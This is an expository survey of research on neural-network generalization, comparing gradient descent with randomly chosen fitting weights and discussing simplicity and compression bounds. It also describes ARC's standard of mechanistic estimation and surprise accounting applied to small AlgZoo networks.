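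Other evidence for the hypothesis comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), in which researchers deliberately produced bad networks by adding examples with wrong labels to the normal training examples. These networks fit the normal examples but did badly on new inputs. The region of similar weights around such a network was much smaller than the region around a normally trained one. This helps explain why training doesn't end at the bad weights that Barak described, but it covers only one kind of bad network.

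Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found a flaw in it. They fitted 2,000 small image networks to 16 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. With the same starting weights as Chiang and colleagues, drawn evenly between −1 and 1, gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. But those starting weights are too large for gradient descent, because they produce such large outputs that the loss is close to zero as soon as the labels are right. The gradients then become tiny and training nearly stops. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which digit these networks pick.

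Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all 16 training pictures, and further training improved nearly all of them on new pictures. Peleg and Hein conclude that the best functions take up only a small part of the space of weights that fit the training pictures, and that gradient descent has its own bias towards those functions.

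This refutes the claim that the two methods do equally well. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, while randomly chosen weights that fit the training data reached 83% and gradient descent reached 96%. Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why large networks generalize at all and how to make them generalize better. For these two digits, the architecture explains much of why the networks generalize at all, but the training method matters more for improving their generalization.

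### The effect of more data

Guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A function that labels pictures by coin toss gets all 16 pictures right once in 65,536 attempts, and all 32 right once in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32. To study larger training sets, researchers have to estimate how many weight settings give each level of accuracy without drawing them one by one.

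In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang and colleagues compared typical networks that have a low training loss with networks found by gradient descent. They studied networks with up to a million weights, using a method from physics that treats each weight as a particle. According to the 2026 journal version, the typical networks generally did better on new inputs, especially when the networks were narrow. This is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result.

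Pakman and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the amount of data. They used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits or ten kinds of clothing. Their program flips a few weights at a time and records the training and test accuracy after each move. It is steered away from combinations of the two accuracies that it has already visited often, and the researchers use the amount of steering needed to calculate how many weight settings have each combination. The longest run took 645 hours. Nearly all the settings that fit every training example have a test accuracy close to a single value, so a setting drawn at random from them would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value too.

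The table gives the test accuracy at this peak for the smallest of their three architectures, and the accuracy gradient descent reached using all the examples at every step.

| Training examples | Digits, random weights | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random weights | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
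| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's advantage shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. The other architectures mostly showed the same trend. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data grows.

That conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage. A gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On digits, random weights gave 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. For the other two architectures, the ratio was also higher at 600 examples than at 30 on digits, and lower on clothing. So the clothing results support the explanation, but the digit results don't clearly support it. Pakman and colleagues also point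 out that their binary networks differ from the usual kind.

The studies also disagree about the effect of network size. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks did better after gradient descent but no better with random weights, so they attribute the benefit of width to the training method. Deeper networks did worse with random weights, and gradient descent at best offset this. Pakman and colleagues found that random weights usually did slightly better in wider networks and had mixed results in deeper ones. In 2025, theorists found a third pattern in matrix factorization, in which a model learns an unknown table of numbers as a product of several smaller tables. They proved that guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth, and that gradient descent does better than guess-and-check in the wide case.

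These results don't contradict one another, because the tasks and networks differ, but they show that no simple rule about size holds. The best way to settle the matter would be to take the same ordinary networks and estimate the accuracy of well-tuned gradient descent and of weights chosen at random from those that fit the training data, with training sets that grow from dozens of examples to tens of thousands. If the ratio of their mistakes approached 1, the architecture would be enough to explain generalization on large datasets. If random weights kept making twice as many mistakes as gradient descent, a theory would have to explain how gradient descent avoids the extra ones.

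### How much of the starting preference survives

Training could also erase the preference that random networks have. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested one aspect of this on CIFAR-10 by multiplying the random starting weights of a nine-layer network by different factors. With ordinary gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, although the network fitted over 99.5% of the training images in every case. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

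Like the networks of Peleg and Hein, this network should give nearly the same answers before training whatever the size of its weights. The random networks therefore had nearly the same preference among functions at each weight size, so something in training must have caused the large differences in accuracy. This is strong evidence that the architecture alone does not explain generalization.

The differences shrank to about 4 points with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. They disappeared with a standard combination of a higher learning rate, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the pictures, which also gave the best accuracy, 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the techniques that improve generalization are the same ones that remove the influence of a network's starting weights. But they measured only the effect of the starting weights' size. Training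 could remove that effect and still lead to functions that random weights tend to produce.

### A theorem about random fitting weights

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, approach the question by proving what happens without any help from the training method. They consider a large network with $D$ layers of $W$ units each, and pick its weights evenly at random from all the settings that fit $n$ training examples. They assume that some smaller network, with $d$ layers of $w$ units, also computes the right answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the random network's error on new inputs is then at most

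$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

An error here means an answer that is off by more than a small tolerance. The proof counts the ways to hide the small network inside the large one. Suppose the small network has 10 units per layer and the large one has 1,000. The small network's weights are copied onto 10 units in each layer of the large one. The other 990 units are switched off by strongly negative biases (constants added to their totals) and very weak connections from the 10. These 990 units always output zero, so the weights on the connections leaving them can take any value. Only about 10,000 of a layer's million weights have to stay close to particular values, and the other 99% are free.

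This extends the earlier counting argument to networks with continuous weights. Each hidden copy of the small network comes with an enormous volume of weight settings that give almost the same answers. Functions that do badly on new inputs may take up more volume at first, but every additional training example rules some of them out, while the copies always fit. With enough examples, the copies and their nearly equivalent settings take up more volume than the bad functions that remain.

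Gon Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2024 for weights restricted to a fixed list of values. Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, by adding units that respond only to tiny regions around the mislabelled examples. The network can then fit the wrong labels and still give the right answer almost everywhere else, as with Nagarajan and Kolter's bulges.

The theorem confirms that an architecture can favour functions that generalize, no matter how the weights are chosen from those that fit the training data. But the guarantee gets weaker as the network grows, so it doesn't explain why larger networks often do better. If the small network has 2 layers and the large one has 10, the formula gives $10 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 / n$, which is below 100% only with more than 200,000 examples. That is far fewer than the large network's 9 million weights, but still more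 than most image collections contain. If some labels are wrong, the bound can't fall below roughly $W$ times the share of wrong labels, which is 1,000% for 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels.

Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody trains networks by random choice. Their theorem also requires that a small network can compute the right answers. If the labels came from coin tosses, no small network could compute them, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

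### The no-free-lunch theorems

A learner needs some assumption, such as a preference for simple functions, to do better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. Suppose an input consists of the answers to three yes/no questions, so there are eight possible inputs, each with one of two labels. If the learner has seen the labels of six, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever it predicts for them, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Its average accuracy over the four cases is 50%, the same as random guessing.

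The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this example. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites a version from a textbook, which holds that for every learning method there is a source of data on which it will probably do badly. This includes methods that prefer simple functions. In the model with two weights, gradient descent predicts 1 for the new input, which is a bad prediction if the true rule is (5, 0).

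Theorists can still prove weaker guarantees that hold for all sources of data. Bounds based on VC dimension, for example, limit only the generalization gap, which is the difference between a function's error on the training data and its error on new data. The best function in the class may still be bad, but a high training error will show this. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the new explanations of deep learning have lost this advantage without anyone noticing.

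### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers, divide the usual explanation of generalization into three steps. First, training consistently favors some of the functions that fit the training data over others. Second, this amounts to a preference for simple functions. Third, simple functions do better on new inputs. Mathematicians have proved the first step for linear models. The second is an interpretation, and Sterkenburg and colleagues think no one has properly justified the third.

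Some researchers argue that the classical theorems can't justify explaining generalization by a preference for simple functions, because those theorems concern simple classes of functions rather than simple individual functions. A class is simple in the classical sense if it can fit few patterns of labels, even if its members are very complicated. For example, someone could fill a thousand tables with random labels for every possible picture. Each table is complicated, but the class has only a thousand members. With 50,000 training examples, the bound for finite classes caps the generalization gap at 1.1 percentage points for all of them.

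Functions with short formulas can still form a class with infinite VC dimension. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, for example, have a single adjustable number, $\alpha$. But however many suitably placed points there are, some large $\alpha$ makes the curve positive or negative at them in any chosen pattern. The classical theorems therefore don't guarantee that a curve fitted from this class will succeed on new inputs.

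Whether a single function is simple also depends on the language used to describe it. A function with a short description in one code can have a long description in another. Similarly, which solution has the smallest norm depends on the units of the inputs. In the model with two weights, suppose the first input is a length in centimetres, and someone records it in millimetres instead. The training example (1, 2) becomes (10, 2), and the new input (1, 0) becomes (10, 0). Gradient descent from zero again finds the solution with the smallest norm, but that solution now predicts 4.8 for the new input instead of 1, even though only the units have changed.

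For these reasons, Sterkenburg and colleagues believe that researchers now appeal to simplicity where they used to appeal to a theorem. Calling the preferred functions "simple" makes a substantive assumption about which functions are good look like an application of Occam's razor.

### The reply from compression bounds

Wilson can answer that the Occam bound is a theorem about individual functions. It holds for any source of data and any description language chosen before seeing the examples.

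Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate this reply in a footnote. They accept that the compression bounds hold, but point out that the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code. The connection to generalization therefore depends on an assumption about the data. They quote Lotfi and colleagues, who attribute their good results to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real-world datasets.

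Once a network has been compressed, its small file size is an observation rather than an assumption, so the bound explains why that particular compressed network has a small gap between training error and true error. The bound is as general in this respect as the classical theorems, which also need a low training error before they can guarantee a low true error. But it can't explain why the network had such a short description, since the same architecture trained on random labels has none.

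The Occam bound also supports the philosophers' point about simplicity, because its proof doesn't use simplicity in the everyday sense. The proof relies on the fact that only a few functions can have short names, and on someone having assigned the names before seeing the data. For example, someone could give each of the thousand random tables a ten-bit name in advance. If one of them then fitted the training examples, the bound would be just as strong for it as for any elegant formula with a ten-bit description.

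In practice, people don't use codes as strange as that one. A program written in one general-purpose programming language also runs in another if an interpreter is added, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most the length of the interpreter. That difference hardly matters for very long descriptions, but the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 allows only about 12,000 bits, and an interpreter could easily be that long.

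A theorem that derived the compressibility of trained networks from a measurable property of the data would close the gap. The property, of photographs for example, would have to be defined without reference to any network. The theorem would show that ordinary training on data with this property leads to a function with a short description in a code fixed beforehand. *Deep lifts* proves part of this for random weights, but it assumes that a small network exists rather than deriving it.

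### Why simple functions might suit the data

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to defend the third step, without endorsing any of them. The boldest is to claim that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that reasoning about physical reality should rest on the principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Wilson makes a related empirical claim, citing evidence from Micah Goldblum and colleagues that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards functions with short descriptions.

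Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a claim this general is hard to believe and explains little. One can't use the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple and then explain that success by the world's simplicity. To avoid this circularity, someone would have to measure the simplicity of many kinds of data without using neural networks, and show that the measurements predict where networks succeed. The simplicity of physical laws wouldn't be enough, because simple laws can produce complicated data. For example, the pseudorandom strings in Fortnow's proof come from a short program, but no efficient learner can predict them.

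A second defence is that people make the data simple. The creators of CIFAR-10 chose ten distinct classes and cut every picture to the same small size, and someone checked the labels. A collection made for sorting into classes will probably contain patterns that help with sorting, even if nobody put them there deliberately. If so, networks should generalize worse from carelessly collected data, even with the same amount of data and equally accurate labels. The defence is less plausible for language models, which learn from text that people wrote for other purposes. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that in such cases people do little more than gather what is already there.

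The most modest defence is to give up the general principle and look for assumptions that hold in particular fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward have argued that photographs have very specific statistical properties, including correlations among many pixels and patterns that follow power laws across scales. They think deep networks succeed on images because the networks are good at finding this structure. It is unclear whether this structure should be called simple.

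Damien Teney and colleagues provide evidence that the preference for simple functions helps with some kinds of data but not others. They trace the preference to a rule, used in most networks, that turns negative totals into zero. They found that networks with this rule are close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data, such as spreadsheets.

A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong pattern. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the example of telling water birds from land birds. The background is a tempting shortcut, because most water birds in the pictures are near water. They suggest that a network acts roughly like a program that tries to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. For $N$ examples, a rule costs

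$$\text{bits to describe the rule} + N \times \text{extra bits per example}$$

where the extra bits are what it takes to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose that the background rule takes 200 bits and 0.3 extra bits per picture, while a rule based on the shape of the bird takes 5,000 bits and 0.1 extra bits. With fewer than 24,000 pictures the background rule is cheaper, and beyond that the shape rule is.

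More data can also do harm. Suppose each photographer's pictures carry a watermark, and some photographers take mostly water birds. A rule that also uses the watermarks might take 50,000 bits to describe and no extra bits for each picture. At 450,000 pictures, it becomes the rule with the shortest total description, but it fails on pictures from new photographers. With fewer pictures, the preference for short descriptions protects the network from relying on watermarks. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and report that networks switched from one feature to another in the order the calculation predicts.

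This makes the local view testable. If researchers can measure how many bits it takes to describe each pattern in a dataset, they can predict before training which one a network will learn and how well it will do. Cagnetta and colleagues did something similar for text, predicting learning curves from the statistics of the language, though they needed trained models to estimate one of their two quantities. A convincing result for simplicity would have to show both where a preference for short descriptions helps and where it hurts. On data where the best rule takes many bits, a network with a weaker preference should do better, and researchers should be able to predict where that will happen by measuring the data.

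## Whether any trained network has been fully explained

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully worked out how a small network does modular addition, although their formulas left out 79 of its 512 units. Whether that counts as a full explanation depends on the standard, and most researchers who claim to have explained a network don't state one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a quantitative standard. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied it to networks from a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. ARC considers a network with 10 weights fully explained and one with 32 weights more or less explained. It spent considerable effort on one with 432 weights but did not manage to explain it.

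### Explanation as an estimate of performance

For ARC, to explain why a trained network performs well is to produce a mechanistic estimate of its loss. Such an estimate deduces the network's performance from its weights instead of inferring it from test results. (ARC mostly works with accuracy, which is closely related to the loss and easier to follow.)

A crude estimate of a network's accuracy is easy to get. If the network has to choose between ten positions, we can guess 10% without knowing anything else about it. A better estimate must use the steps by which the weights turn inputs into answers, so the learned algorithm explains why the network does well. This connects the question of why networks succeed on new inputs to the question of what steps they follow. A mechanistic estimate goes directly from the weights to the expected performance, whereas a generalization bound starts from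 the training error.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how a mechanistic estimate differs from one based on sampling. Suppose a rough analysis of a network's weights suggests an average output of 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. A mechanistic estimate can take account of those 100 inputs, but it has to stay at 0 for all the others until someone finds something in the weights that explains the 1s.

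### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC tests a mechanistic estimate by comparing it with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. For a network with accuracy $p$, an estimate from $N$ runs has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}$$

The 432-weight network has an accuracy of 95.3%, so an estimate from 10,000 runs is typically within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation has to come equally close. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks, which it produces either by training from different random starting weights or by adding noise to the weights of one network.

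ARC conjectures that it is always possible to pass this test. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) credits the conjecture, known as the matching sampling principle, to Eric Neyman and colleagues. Under this conjecture, for any network and any amount of computation, some mechanistic estimate is at least as accurate as sampling, provided the estimator gets suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice can be about as long as the list of weights.

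The argument for the conjecture is informal. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit will output 1 half of the time, but it does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference. ARC argues that a difference too large to be chance must have a cause. Different parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, and the advice can include this fact. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits of the input, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is then no deeper reason to find, but the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations, which takes less work than 10,000 samples.

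ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore split each input into two parts. The estimator now receives a randomly chosen first part and has to estimate the average output as the second part varies. There are normally too many possible first parts for the advice to list all the answers.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC considers it even harder to show that an explanation is complete. To do this, it uses a method called surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes/no inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. To someone with no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits.

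An explanation lowers this total but also adds bits of its own, because every fact it relies on could have been otherwise. For example, it takes 1 bit to state that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now adds only 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107. The best explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always TRUE. Matching up the gates of the two halves takes another 22 bits, but then nothing about the output is surprising, so the total is 23 bits.

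ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the bits of optimization used to select the network. Picking the best of about a thousand candidates, for instance, is 10 bits of optimization. This standard gives a sensible answer for memorised facts. If a network stores a list of capitals and no explanation has a lower total surprise than the list, the list is a good enough explanation.

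However, the totals depend on a convention about which alternatives are equally likely. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that an AND gate would have been just as likely, and what to assume is much less clear for a trained network.

### The network with 10 weights

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a few hidden units after each. The activity of the units, $h$, starts at zero and follows

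$$h_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\; W^{hi} x + W^{hh} h_{\text{old}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the number just read, and $W^{hi}$ and $W^{hh}$ are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table, $W^{oh}$, turns the activity into a score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. The numbers are independent draws from a bell curve around zero.

The smallest of these networks has two units and reads two numbers, so it only has to say which is smaller. ARC first rescaled the units, which doesn't affect the answers, so that the two input weights became +1 and −1. The other eight weights then have this pattern:

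$$W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -p & q \\ r & -s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{oh} = \begin{pmatrix} + & - \\ - & + \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $p$ and $s$ lie between 0 and 1, while $q$ and $r$ are at least 1. If the first number, $x_0$, is positive, the first unit holds $x_0$ after reading it and the second unit holds zero. After the second number, $x_1$, the units hold

$$\max(0,\; x_1 - p\,x_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\; r\,x_0 - x_1)$$

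Activity in the first unit favours the answer that $x_0$ is smaller, and activity in the second favours $x_1$. If $x_1$ is below $p\,x_0$, only the second unit is active. The network then picks $x_1$, which is right because $p$ is at most 1. If $x_1$ is above $r\,x_0$, only the first unit is active and the network correctly picks $x_0$. Between these limits both units are active, and the score for $x_1$ minus the score for $x_0$ is

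$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

with two positive coefficients that depend on the weights. The network is right throughout this region only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal, because $\Delta$ then changes sign exactly where the two numbers are equal. When $x_0$ is negative, $q$ and $s$ produce three more regions in the same way.

The network is therefore always right in four of the six regions, and in the other two it depends on a balance between the coefficients. ARC found that the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. If each pair of numbers is a point in the plane, the network goes wrong only in two thin wedges next to the diagonal line $x_0 = x_1$, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. All directions from the centre are equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

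$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes only a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The surprise adds up to about 40 bits. The signs of the ten weights account for 10 bits, and whether each entry of $W^{hh}$ is above or below 1 in size accounts for 4 more. ARC counts another 4 for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active unit. The two close agreements account for 11 bits each. The total could be 36 bits instead, because the four comparisons between coefficients follow from the sizes of the entries of $W^{hh}$.

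ARC writes that 40 bits "plausibly" matches the amount of optimization, since training probably had to tune the coefficients to be almost equal. This is the least certain step, because ARC did not measure that amount separately, but the estimate itself is hard to fault. The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand. If $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ are all 1 and the output weights are all +1 or −1, one unit computes $x_1 - x_0$, the other computes $x_0 - x_1$, and whichever result is positive gives the answer.

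### The networks with 32 and 432 weights

Checking one region at a time soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 32-weight network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling, but ARC is less sure that this amounts to a full understanding. The analysis also led to a handmade version with 99.99% accuracy.

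The 432-weight network has 16 units and reads ten numbers. Here ARC looked for units with recognisable jobs and found five. If one ignores the small weights, each new number $x$ changes units 2 and 4 as follows:

$$u_2 \leftarrow u_2 + u_4, \qquad u_4 \leftarrow \max(0,\; x - u_2 - u_4)$$

The sum of the two units is the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers were negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum from before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more units use this running maximum:

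$$u_7 \leftarrow \max(0,\; u_2 + u_4 - x)$$
$$u_6 \leftarrow \max(0,\; u_2 - x)$$
$$u_1 \leftarrow \max(0,\; u_2 + u_4 + u_6 - u_7 - x)$$

Unit 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the number before that. For the list 4, 1, 6, 3, 2, the units take these values:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
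|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, unit 1 leaves out the 6, so the maximum drops to 4 and the difference from the latest number is 2. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest. The new maximum is then the second-largest number, which the network has to locate. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-unit network that computes all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time.

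The trained network has only 16 units, so it cannot be a copy of the handmade one. Most of the remaining 11 units are strongly connected to many others, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the handmade network. ARC also ignored the small weights, and the resulting errors matter more for the more complicated units. ARC therefore has no estimate of the 95.3% that is competitive with sampling.

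Knowing the network's task doesn't help much in predicting its accuracy. Someone who knows only that it finds the second-largest number would predict 100% accuracy, which is 4.7 points too high. Sampling typically gets equally close after about 20 runs.

### Attempts since January 2026

One reader who took up the challenge in the comments on ARC's post found a formula for the signals that four of the units receive, based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, but the commenter only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern and hadn't examined most of the other units. Another commenter, Keane, divided the units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and said there was more to find. Neither comment gives an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights.

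Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC cannot yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He is probably referring to general methods rather than analysis by hand, which would make his statement consistent with ARC's verdict on the 10-weight network.

A commenter on Christiano's post claimed to have computed the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The commenter said the result, 0.953019, matched sampling to all six decimals. That match is a reason for doubt, because sampling would need tens of billions of runs to be reliable to the sixth decimal. The commenter may instead have sorted the mistakes in one sample by type and added them up again, which always reproduces that sample's total. The commenter has kept the code private.

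Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, still described the networks as uninterpreted in his August 31 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026). He argued for matching sampling as a practical target on the way to complete understanding.

ARC has reached that target for some untrained networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, estimates the average output of such a network without running it. The algorithm describes the activity in each layer by its averages, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of the same kind, and calculates each layer's statistics from those of the layer before. For example, if a unit's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and negative totals are replaced with zero, the unit's average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. On networks with four hidden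 layers of 256 units, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling over a wide range of compute limits, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimates competitive with sampling for several mathematical problems with random ingredients.

These methods rely on the weights being random, which keeps the distribution of activity close to a bell curve. Training can make particular departures from that curve important, and the methods don't identify which ones to track. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with untrained networks as the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation after every step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

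Even untrained networks have not been fully explained. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to find better methods, notes that current methods break down as networks get deeper. The contest uses only untrained networks because AIcrowd and ARC consider trained ones "remarkably hard". ARC announced a prize pool of at least $100,000.

### Proofs of accuracy

A mathematical proof that a network reaches a certain accuracy is a stricter standard than an estimate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each has about 8,300 weights, far more than ARC's networks, but their algorithm is simpler. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller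 by one, then copies the number that gets the most.

One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 17 million possible lists, which takes about $2^{47}$ operations and requires no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues found a proof that only checks lists with at most three different numbers, because if a network of this type is right on the relevant ones, it must also be right on the rest. This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Proofs that use the full account of the algorithm take about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guarantees only about 70%, and some guarantee almost nothing.

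The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the team didn't understand. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, each made up of a simple pattern and a small remainder. The remainders have little effect in practice, but the team could not prove this without multiplying out the tables. Without that step, a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of remainders, which is orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. Networks that fitted the simple pattern more closely got better guarantees from proofs of the same length, which suggests that the guarantees reflect how accurate the explanation is.

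ARC funded this work but concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC compares the problem to the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. A mechanistic estimate can likewise treat the remainders as random until someone points out a pattern in them. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, analysed the same kind of transformer this way, and the estimates came much closer to its true accuracy than the guarantees did. But such an estimate can be wrong if the remainders contain a pattern that nobody has noticed.

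### Translation into programs

Another standard is to translate a network into ordinary code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks. For each of 62 tasks, they searched for the smallest network that made no mistakes, then looked for clusters in the activity of its hidden units. The network for adding binary numbers had four clusters, which stood for the four combinations of an output digit and a carry. The program then searched for short formulas that gave the next cluster from the current one and the new input. The resulting code takes the carry and the two new digits. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these three digits are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. This is the carrying method taught in schools, applied to binary numbers. The team used proof-checking software to verify that the code adds any two binary numbers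 correctly.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. It failed on the running maximum, which units 2 and 4 of ARC's network compute. Michaud and colleagues explain that noise sometimes blurs the clusters, and that some networks store information as continuous quantities rather than separate states. ARC's networks read arbitrary decimal numbers, so there is no reason to expect their activity to form clusters. Michaud and colleagues also left out every task on which they could not train a perfect network, so none of their programs had to account for a network's mistakes. The 432-weight network's mistakes are a large part of why it is hard to explain by ARC's standard.

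Two newer methods apply to transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small transformers into RASP, a programming language designed to mirror a transformer's operations. The result is often a short, readable program when the network also works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses a transformer designed to be translated into code, and recovers programs of 22 to 31 lines from one-layer versions. On a task about a spring, it never recovered a valid program from one-layer networks with a single attention head, but always did from those with two.

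Goworek and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 write a Breakout network by hand, without any training. This network is even easier to translate into rules, but the translation is exact only for positions that can occur in a real game. A program can therefore match a network on every ordinary input and still differ from it on unusual ones.

### Objections to ARC's standard

A full explanation of a network should cover its mistakes, which is why it should include an estimate of the network's accuracy. This requirement is demanding only when the network makes mistakes. Someone can understand how to add by carrying digits without calculating how often the method gives the right answer, but that calculation is trivial because a flawless method is right 100% of the time.

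ARC responds to the complaint that its standard is too high by arguing that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so nobody could completely explain a language model without first being able to explain networks like those in AlgZoo. This is a good answer to people who want a complete account of a large model, but it is less relevant to pragmatic researchers who want to know one thing about a model, such as whether it recognises when it is being tested.

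A more serious objection is that an explanation could meet the standard without anyone understanding the network. ARC accepts this. It expects that the explanation of a large network may be as long as the network and just as unreadable, and intends it for an algorithm rather than a person. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but not necessarily "interpretability".

A commenter asked Christiano what such an explanation of a chess program would look like, and whether it would contain the rules of chess. Christiano replied that it should let someone estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing out many games, though it wouldn't explain the rules to a person. If something hidden in the program made it play badly in certain positions, the estimate for those positions should be lower.

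ARC's tests therefore measure how complete an explanation is, and an explanation that no one can follow could pass both. ARC's account of five units in the 432-weight network explains part of how the network works, but it doesn't bring the network any closer to passing until someone turns it into an accurate estimate.

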